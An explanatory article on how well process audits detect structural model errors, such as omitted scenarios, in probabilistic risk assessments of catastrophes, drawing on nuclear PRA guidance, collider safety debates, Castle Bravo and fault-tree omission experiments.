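# Whether process audits can catch structural model error in catastrophic risk estimates

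## What a process audit examines and what structural error is

A catastrophic risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that an activity causes a disaster within a given time. Engineers produce these estimates for nuclear reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft, and regulators use them to decide what to permit. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, B. John Garrick (2018), who helped found the field, wanted the same methods applied far more widely, including to pandemics, nuclear war and machine superintelligence.

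A process audit checks how analysts arrived at a risk estimate. People use these audits for catastrophic risks because the disasters are too rare for anyone to wait and see whether the estimate was right. Audits easily catch some mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, but structural model error is harder to catch. It is a fault in what the risk model contains or in how its parts connect, and better input numbers cannot repair it. Often the fault is an omitted scenario, a route to the disaster that the model leaves out. People ask how well audits catch such faults largely because of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan and the bank models of 2008. Many of those bank models relied on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability.

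### How analysts build an estimate

The standard method in nuclear power is probabilistic risk assessment, which combines accident sequences and failure probabilities into an overall accident frequency. Its usual definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each scenario sᵢ gets a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

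R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The rest of the analysis depends on the list of scenarios sᵢ. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however likely it is.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its first assessments of this kind in the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes a method that starts with the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. Analysts then list the initiating events that could lead to that outcome, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they identify the further failures that would have to follow, multiply the probabilities along each sequence, and add the results for all sequences that end in the same outcome.

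Two kinds of diagram represent the logic. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails. A fault tree runs backwards from one unwanted event, such as the loss of all electric power, to the combinations of faults that could produce it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and if they are independent the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins faults when any one of them is enough, and for rare faults the probabilities roughly add. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) warns that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst judged realistic, not every possible cause of failure.

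A hypothetical nuclear plant loses outside power about once in ten years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. Multiplying 1/10 by 1/100 by 1/100 gives a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 that the plant loses all power and damages its core. Suppose the yearly probability of core damage is 1 in 200,000 from a broken pipe combined with failed pumps, and 1 in 500,000 from a fire in the control cables. The three probabilities sum to 1.7 in 100,000 a year.

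Suppose the site also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that destroys the cooling system, but nobody put floods on the list.

| Version of the estimate | Yearly probability of core damage | Multiple of the listed total |
|---|---|---|
| The three listed scenarios | 1.7 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Every listed number 10% higher | 1.87 in 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Second generator fails one time in ten once the first has failed | 10.7 in 100,000 | about 6 |
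| Flood added | 101.7 in 100,000 | about 60 |

A team could spend years refining the pump data and change the estimate by only a tenth, whereas adding the missing flood scenario changes it by a factor of sixty. The row about the generators is also a structural error, although it doesn't involve a missing scenario. The two generators may share a fuel tank, so that whatever stops one tends to stop the other, but the model treats them as independent.

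Analysts report uncertainty, often by running the calculation many times with varied inputs (the Monte Carlo method). The resulting error bars cover only doubt about the listed rows, so they don't account for the omitted flood. If all three listed numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total ranges from about 0.6 to 5 in 100,000, but the true figure is twenty times the top of that range.

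Not every omission matters this much. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019) point out in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* that any plant has infinitely many possible futures. They count a set of scenarios as comprehensive once the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the analysis to settle whether the system is safe. This standard is workable. If the regulator's limit for the invented plant is 1 in 10,000 a year, unlisted risk can reach 8.3 in 100,000 a year before the verdict changes, and the flood's risk is twelve times that.

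### Why waiting does not settle the matter

Outcome scoring means judging an estimate by comparing it with what later happened. It works well for weather forecasts, because each result arrives the next day. But suppose one analyst puts the plant's yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and another, who knows about the flood, puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten years then pass without an accident. The probability of this is 0.99999¹⁰, or 0.9999, if the lower figure is right, and 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, if the higher figure is right. An observer who began at even odds between the two figures should now give the lower one a probability of 50.2%. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 2,300 years without an accident.

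Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) also point out in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that forty years of plant operation without an accident is negligible evidence for an estimate of one accident in a million years. Some parts of the estimate can be tested against outcomes, because pumps and valves fail often enough to count, but the overall accident rate can't be tested this way.

Pooling records from many plants helps somewhat. Four hundred plants over ten years give 4,000 plant-years, and if every plant had a 1 in 1,000 risk of flooding each year, the probability of seeing no floods would be only about 2%. But other plants do not share a risk that comes from one plant's river and badly placed generator room.

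Kaplan and Garrick responded to a hypothetical critic who distrusts any risk analysis because it omits scenarios nobody has thought of. They replied, in part, that the critic's preferred alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too, which is fair. They also proposed adding a row called "other" to the list of scenarios and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet, since otherwise it would have its own row.

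If such events occur at random with a true frequency of φ per year, the probability of a record of T years without one is e^(−φT). The record is therefore strong evidence against frequencies well above 1/T but almost no evidence about those below it. After 10,000 plant-years without such an event, a frequency of 3 in 10,000, about eighteen times the listed total of the invented plant, would still have had a 5% chance of producing the same record. Below that level, the number in the "other" row is mostly the analyst's prior opinion. The remedy also assumes that analysts add every scenario that has ever occurred, which an auditor would want to check.

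So trust in the estimate has to come from how people made it. Rae and colleagues call this relying on "process claims". These claims have been tested less than their importance would suggest. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) found much less academic research on whether quantitative risk analyses are valid than one would expect from their wide use in industry.

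### Where an estimate can fail

An estimate can fail in its calculation, its input numbers, its structure or its framing, and an auditor's chances differ greatly between them.

Calculation errors are the easiest to find, because anyone who redoes the sums can catch a column added wrongly or a spreadsheet that handles very small numbers inaccurately. Input numbers are more a matter of judgement. Data on rare failures are scarce, and an analyst may have to choose between industry-wide figures, which cover many machines, and local ones, which fit the plant better. Still, the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods for this parameter uncertainty as fairly mature and those for the other kinds of uncertainty as much less formal.

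Structural errors are errors in what a model contains or how its parts connect. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a safety system for which nobody is sure whether one pump is enough or the plant needs two. The answer changes the logic at the top of the fault tree, and the standard technique for ranking the importance of individual inputs cannot explore this uncertainty. The most extreme case in Rae and colleagues is a mechanical containment system with an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10⁷². The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt gives that number. Better data on single bolts would not have made the estimate sensible, because one bad batch of steel could weaken all twelve.

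Framing is the choice of what system, period, causes and harms the analysis covers. A nuclear assessment may stop at core damage, go on to the release of radioactive material, or continue to deaths and economic losses. It may cover a reactor at full power and leave out shutdown. These choices aren't wrong in themselves, and Rae and colleagues accept that leaving out a whole category of causes need not invalidate the analysis if the analysts describe its scope adequately. Omitting the invented flood is a matter of framing in a report titled "risk from equipment failures", but a structural error in one titled "risk of core damage". People tend to lose sight of the title by the time they make a decision. Rae and colleagues observe that an audience told the risk is 1 in 100 million if the model is correct may hear only the 1 in 100 million.

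### Three kinds of omission

When a scenario is missing, it matters a good deal for the audit who could have known about it.

Analysts sometimes leave out a contributor to risk that they know about. Drouin and colleagues list ordinary reasons for this, such as having no accepted method for it, running out of budget, or believing its share of the risk to be negligible. For Garrick, the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out above all others was that "our risk assessments are not complete". He thought that analysts often knew how to do better and did not, because the regulations did not require it. In other cases, people outside the team know something that the analysts do not. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls these cases "unknown knowns" and separates them from events that the analysts considered and dismissed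 as too improbable. An auditor would check a dismissed event by examining the argument for dismissing it, but would need to consult outside experts, such as hydrologists, to find an unknown known.

Other scenarios are ones nobody has described but a better search would find. Search methods have known blind spots. According to Rae and colleagues, checklists are good at finding dangerous end states but may miss some of the paths that lead to them. Simulations that follow a system through time find more of the paths, but someone must still specify beforehand which outcomes count as dangerous.

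Finally, some scenarios depend on a mechanism that science has not yet discovered, so analysts cannot identify them. An example would be a metal that cracks in a way no laboratory has seen.

An "unknown unknown" is a scenario that nobody had described when the estimate was made. The term is a convenient excuse because it covers both discoverable and undiscoverable scenarios, while an auditor is blameless only for missing the undiscoverable ones. The distinction is easiest to draw after an accident, but hindsight then makes every scenario look discoverable.

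The remedies also differ for known and unidentified contributors. When analysts know of a contributor but have not modelled it, Drouin and colleagues recommend a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst reasonable values and shows that the contribution is still small. For the invented plant, this would force somebody to write down a maximum frequency for floods, which may be enough. A bounding analysis cannot work for a scenario that nobody has identified. For those scenarios, the guidance relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of the plant, all of which can help even if nobody foresaw the particular accident.

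### Four kinds of audit

"Independently reviewed" can mean several quite different things, and what separates them most is the material the auditor sees.

In a compliance review, the auditor checks procedures, sign-offs, data sources and version numbers to see whether the team took the required steps and documented them. Documentation matters because nobody can find the deeper errors in an analysis they cannot reconstruct, and Rae and colleagues put poor records at the bottom of their scale of quality for this reason. But they also hold that following the guidance does not ensure an analysis free of major flaws. A compliance reviewer will notice a missing flood analysis if a rule requires one, but will otherwise find the file in order. Garrick also worried that a focus on compliance makes analysts less creative, when the dangerous details are often peculiar to one plant.

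Technical peer review goes further because specialists judge the model itself, including its assumptions, methods, trees, data and supporting arguments. In the American nuclear industry, they follow a standard from two engineering societies, ASME and ANS, which sets detailed requirements for reviewers' qualifications. According to an NRC paper on these reviews, questions about qualifications still come up occasionally. Peer reviewers can spot the shared fuel tank if they have the drawings, but they can notice the flood only if they look beyond the list they received.

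The regulator's own review may not make up for this. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, NRC staff don't need to review an acceptable base assessment in depth, and can concentrate on key assumptions and on relevant areas that the peer reviewers marked as a concern. This is a sensible use of scarce staff time, but it gives the regulator little chance of learning about a scenario the peer reviewers never thought of. Widely shared methods pose a similar problem. Drouin and colleagues allow analysts to skip the alternatives if they adopt a "consensus model", which is one that has a published basis, has been peer reviewed and is widely used. If the consensus model has a gap, a reviewer trained in it has no particular reason to object.

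In an independent reanalysis, a second team builds its own risk model from the drawings, site data and operating records, without starting from the first team's model. Comparing the two models makes it easy to notice a hazard, such as a flood, that only one of them includes. Rae and colleagues suggest that several assessments by people of different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system, even when their total risk estimates disagree wildly. However, reanalysis is expensive, and independence is a matter of degree, since two teams with the same training and the same database may well leave out the same hazard.

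In an adversarial challenge, a team has one task, to find a route to disaster that the analysis misses. The team needs access to both the analysis and the plant, and preferably to the people who run it. Rae and colleagues point out that one real hazard missing from a list proves the list incomplete, although no test can prove it complete. The challengers therefore need to find only one omitted hazard, such as a flood, and don't have to estimate its frequency or build a rival model, at least not at first. If they find nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, because it depends on how good they were, how long they had and how much the plant's owners let them see.

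## How much a passed audit should lower the estimated risk

A risk estimate deserves more trust after an audit finds nothing wrong with it. How much more depends on how likely the analysis was to contain a serious flaw and how often that kind of audit finds such flaws. The usual starting point for this problem is an argument in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) about catastrophes with extremely small stated probabilities.

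### From the reported figure to the risk

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the report's argument is sound. The argument may have a hidden flaw, and its authors cannot fully allow for that within the argument itself. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The rules of probability then give

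P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies P(X|A) and none of the other terms.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The reader thinks the catastrophe is highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts its chance in that case at 1 in 1,000 too. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 times 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and refining the report's own calculation would hardly change it.

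A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true flaw rate should be higher, although physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers.

The correction matters most when the reported figure is tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). That figure can only be P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, because nobody can justify that much confidence in the argument itself. If the reported risk is 10%, a small chance of error barely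 changes the total, and the error could as easily lower the risk as raise it, whereas almost any other value would be higher than a reported risk of one in a billion.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues break the soundness of an argument into three parts. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an analyst needs a theory (gravity), a model that applies it to the case (these bodies, with these positions and masses), and a calculation. With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that all three hold is

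P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons.

Structural model error mostly belongs under M (the model), as when an analyst predicting an asteroid's path leaves out a planet whose gravity matters. Sometimes it belongs under T (the theory). Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out radioactive heating because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet, so an auditor of the time would have passed his calculation.

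Calculation errors are common too, and the chance of making at least one grows with the number of steps. An influential safety paper for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far more than the risk the paper was trying to bound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. This assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them, and they expect that several different arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence.

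The most dramatic model failure that Ord and colleagues describe is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about twice what its designers had predicted. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel. In this reaction, a fast neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a fusion fuel, and leaves a neutron free to make more tritium.

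Two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. Physicists did know little about the reaction in early 1954, and Los Alamos raised its estimate of how readily lithium-7 makes tritium more than sixfold between March and July. But when Bates and Chadwick checked the explanation with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield, and a colleague got similar results with the Livermore laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the error lay elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the reason may never be fully understood. Castle Bravo therefore still shows that expert physicists can be wrong by a factor of two when lives are at stake, but it is no longer good evidence about omissions.

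### The flaw in the collider argument

Before RHIC began colliding heavy atomic nuclei, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The fear that received most attention involved strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Another was vacuum decay, in which a collision would tip space into a lower energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, declared such mechanisms "firmly excluded", partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. Another group used the same kind of evidence to put the strangelet risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

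When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed, because nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed. By their account, this is a minor problem for estimating the risk from strangelets and black holes, because other planets and very old stars have survived too. It remains a problem for vacuum decay, which would kill any observers at the moment they could first see it. They therefore argued from the Earth's age instead. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derived a limit of about one catastrophe per billion years. Since natural collisions of the relevant kind should be at least 1,000 times as dangerous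 as those in accelerators, they put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

Ord and colleagues treat this as a flaw that outsiders found and corrected, but the correction may be flawed too. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that a planet's chance of surviving a given span doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's late formation isn't evidence of how often catastrophes happen. The inference works only for a catastrophe that also prevents planets from forming. It therefore fails for strangelets, black holes and asteroids, though arguably not for vacuum decay, which he doesn't include in his examples. He added that the factor of 1,000 falls to 10 on the most conservative assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

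Kent had already caught a cruder mistake, described in his *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the reviewers stated that the rival group's bound was 100 million times lower than safety required. Yet a bound 100 million times higher would have been consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. The reviewers withdrew the statement after Kent criticised it. By then, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no effort to seek authorisation again. His criticism was a success for outside review, although it came too late to affect the decision. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) stresses that the criticism doesn't imply that RHIC is dangerous.

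### What a pass is worth

Let f be the chance, before the audit, that an analysis contains a serious flaw, and let d be the detection rate, the share of such flaws that the audit finds. Assume for now that the auditors never reject a sound analysis. An analysis can then pass because it is sound, which has probability 1 − f, or because it is flawed and the auditors missed the flaw, which has probability f(1 − d). So

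P(flawed | pass) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They are based on an assumed 10% chance of a serious flaw before the audit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, which is about the risk that the omitted flood posed to the hypothetical plant.

| Audit result | Chance that the analysis is flawed | Risk from that flaw |
|---|---|---|
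| No audit | 10% | 10 in 100,000 |
| Pass, detection rate 20% | 8.2% | 8.2 in 100,000 |
| Pass, detection rate 80% | 2.2% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| Pass, detection rate 99% | 0.11% | 0.11 in 100,000 |

After the weakest of these audits, the overall risk is about 8 in 100,000, whether the report gives a risk of one in a million or one in a billion. To bring the risk from flaws down to one in a billion as well, an audit could miss no more than about 1 flaw in 110,000.

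The table also gives a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on the 1 in 1,000 figure. When most of the risk comes from possible flaws, a pass lowers the estimate by slightly less than the detection rate, d. Passing an audit that finds a fifth of serious flaws lowers the estimate by 18%, and passing one that finds four-fifths lowers it by 78%. The size of the reduction therefore depends almost entirely on d, which experimenters have measured for only a few kinds of review.

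A pass is weaker evidence that an analysis is sound the more often auditors reject sound analyses. If they reject flawed analyses at rate d and sound ones at rate a, a pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − a). A pass leaves the odds unchanged if the audit rejects a fifth of flawed analyses and a fifth of sound ones, even though such an audit may look strict.

An audit's overall detection rate can also be much higher than its detection rate for structural errors. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of a calculation error and a 5% chance of a structural one, and that the audit catches 95% of calculation errors but only 10% of structural errors. Its overall detection rate is 52.5%. After a pass, the chance of a calculation error is about 0.3%, but the chance of a structural error is still 4.7%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the model's structure, and a structural error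 can change the answer by a factor of sixty.

### Why structural errors survive review

An auditor can find a calculation error by redoing the sums, but can find an omitted scenario only by thinking of it unprompted. The auditor will usually have learned what can go wrong from the same courses, textbooks and past assessments as the analyst.

For example, none of the early theory papers that Ord and colleagues found on black holes at colliders treated them as a hazard, mainly because the papers all assumed that the black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. That assumption is very probably right, but a reviewer from the same field would have had little reason to ask what happens if it is wrong. Shared sources have a similar effect. Bates and Chadwick found the lithium story in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular histories, so a fact-checker who consulted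 several of them would have found that they agreed.

Extra audits add little if the auditors all miss the same flaws. Suppose an analysis starts with a 10% chance of being flawed. If it passes ten independent audits, each with a 20% chance of catching a flaw, that chance falls to 1.2%. If all ten auditors share the same training and can detect only the same fifth of flaws, it falls only to 8.2%, the same as after one audit. A separate team that builds its own model may do better if its members really think differently.

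The standard that auditors check an analysis against is itself a model, and its writers can also leave things out when they decide which hazards matter and how much detail is enough. The American standard for nuclear assessments includes criteria for screening out hazards, component failures and human errors that seem insignificant. If one of those criteria is wrong, the analyst can discard an important scenario and the auditor will mark the step as correct. Drouin and colleagues mention ageing and organisational factors as effects that nuclear assessments typically omit, partly because there is no agreed way to include them.

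In some industries, the probability also comes from the standard. Barrett and colleagues describe an "indirect" approach in which developers justify a probabilistic claim by showing that they followed a standard, such as the ones for car electronics or aircraft software. An auditor can confirm that they followed it, but the claimed probability still depends on whether the standard's writers were right about what following it achieves.

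### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with complete certainty that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so destruction seems just as likely if the pencil is not dropped, and the two risks cancel. That reply works for pencils but not for colliders, because physicists had proposed specific mechanisms for a collider disaster, and switching the machine off would avoid the danger.

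*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related objection, Pascal's mugging, that if a threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it would prohibit almost anything. The paper answers partly that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. That is a fair reply, but it also puts those estimates outside the range where the formula makes much difference. If someone reports a 10% risk, an auditor has to check whether the figure is too high as well as too low.

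Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported figures at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. A flaw in the argument doesn't show that the activity is dangerous, and Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use. Accidents at other plants offer a rough guide for a reactor, but for a new kind of experiment, people may have only general scientific judgement to rely on.

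The calculation can also be run in reverse to find how unlikely disaster must be, given a flawed safety argument, for the overall risk to be acceptable. "Probing the Improbable" does this for the LHC, with 6.5 billion lives at stake and, purely for illustration, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. The paper calls it too bold to assume such a value without a substantive argument. In the audit example, where the chance of a flaw is 8.2% after the pass, a reported risk of one in a billion can stand only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 80 million even when the analysis is wrong. The audit pass cannot justify that figure, though a second, independent argument for safety might.

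### Arguments that need no list of scenarios

A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains, however the accident unfolds. An argument like this sets a limit for every scenario, including those nobody has imagined, so it seems to avoid the problem of omissions entirely.

An early example is the Los Alamos analysis of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Kent finds it convincing because the physicists argued from well-established physical principles that the reaction could not sustain itself. Even so, they noted a "distant probability" that it would spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly put the risk at slightly under three in a million, but nothing in the analysis supports that number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

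The cosmic-ray argument for the LHC is just as general. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays have already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun to about a billion. Cosmic rays should therefore have already created anything the collisions might create, known or unknown, many times over. They acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by a difference in speed, since new particles made by cosmic rays would move fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the collider's would tend to be slow and might stay. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* recounts another loophole, which Kent found in the RHIC bounds. Strangelets that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could still cause a catastrophe at the collider, while almost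 none of those made in space would survive long enough to have visible effects.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with the problem of speed by building their argument in layers. They first argue that any microscopic black hole would decay almost instantly. If it somehow did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, because losing charge depends on quantum principles like those behind the decay. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. That leaves black holes that are both stable and neutral, and here the authors divide the possibilities by the distance at which gravity would begin to behave in its ordinary way:

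- Below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within the natural lifetime of the solar system.
- Above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars which astronomers can still see.

Every possible distance falls under at least one of these, and the overlap between 15 and 200 leaves room for error. The paper also assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer covers part of the risk that would remain if the previous one failed. The layers are less independent than they might look, because the same two people built them all. The LHC safety review, which Mangano also co-wrote, relies heavily on the paper.

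Bounding arguments are easier to audit because the auditor can check a limited set of premises and whether the cases cover every possibility, instead of searching endlessly for scenarios. But the premises can still be wrong, so P(not A) remains above zero, and they may not hold for the next machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and added astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier authors had not considered.

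A valid bound can also be too high to be reassuring. The revised Brookhaven bounds on the strangelet risk over ten years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Kent calculates that the highest bound allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths. And many dangers have no natural counterpart to compare them with. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally cover disasters caused by humans, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms.

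### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear guidance

Nuclear regulators use the term completeness uncertainty for doubt about risks that the model leaves out. Drouin and colleagues list it with parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty as one of three kinds that come from limited knowledge. When an assessment is too narrow for the decision at hand, they say the plant's operator can extend it, restrict the proposed change so that the missing part no longer matters, or show that the missing part is insignificant. Showing that it is insignificant can take one sentence if the missing risk is physically impossible, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise the operator needs a bounding analysis, which is a small-scale bounding argument.

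In the formula, such an analysis brings a known omission back into P(X|A). For unidentified scenarios, the guidance relies on safety margins instead and assigns no number to P(X|not A)P(not A). This is reasonable, because any number would be largely a guess, but it means that the figure regulators compare with their limit is conditional on the model being complete.

Analysts also tend to simplify on the pessimistic side, especially for fires and external hazards, but this doesn't necessarily make up for what they miss. In the invented plant, doubling every listed number would add 1.7 in 100,000, while the missed flood adds 100 in 100,000. Drouin and colleagues warn that pessimistic figures can also mask the real contributors to risk, in which case an auditor who starts with the largest numbers will check the wrong items first.

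## Experiments on whether reviewers notice what is missing

The value of a passed audit depends mostly on the audit's detection rate. Researchers can measure a detection rate by creating a known gap or error and counting how many people notice it. Psychologists have done this with fault trees, and medical editors with manuscripts.

### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment of this kind as *Fault Trees* (1978) and summarised it in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches: the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh covered "All Other Problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many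 delays came from each branch.

Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. Every group's instructions included a warning that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but didn't mention the removed branches.

Students who saw the full tree attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other", but they attributed 14%.

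Most of that small rise occurred because the answers had to add up to 100. A student who never thought of the missing branches would still have scaled up the remaining ones, including "other", which would have gone from 7.8% to 12.8%. The table gives this "gap ignored" figure for each group, calculated from the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if gap ignored | "Other" if gap fully allowed for | Actual "other" |
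|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 16.7% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students behaved almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist. The second group did slightly better, although its tree left out the battery, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause.

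The mechanics in the last row were professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account fully for the deletions, whereas students with the same tree made about 4% of it. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Their adjustment was also still much too small, even though they were familiar with the deleted causes. Mechanics with the full tree attributed a quarter of failures to the ignition alone.

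The two student groups with shortened trees gave answers that cannot both be right. One attributed 86% of failures to the battery, fuel and engine, and the other attributed 77% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. These are separate causes, yet their shares add up to 163%, so at least one group was badly wrong, whatever real breakdown records would show. Nobody checked the answers against such records. They were compared only with other people's guesses, and seeing a cause on a list may itself make people overrate it.

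The experiment is also a fair test of the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding to a risk model, at least when analysts fill it in by judgement. People put far too little in that row, even after being warned that the list was probably incomplete.

A second study by the same researchers repeated the result. It also found, more importantly for audits, that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than did people who saw the full one. So a reviewer who reads the model before judging whether its total seems about right isn't giving an independent opinion, because the gap in the model has probably lowered the reviewer's own estimate too.

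### Why people overlook the gap

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cause that the tree doesn't mention is harder to think of, so it seems rarer. Ambiguity arises when a cause could belong to more than one branch. If there is no branch for the starting system, someone who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter may count it under "battery". "Other" then looks too small, even though the person thought of the cause. Credibility refers to people's trust in whoever drew the tree, which may lead them to assume that nothing important was left out.

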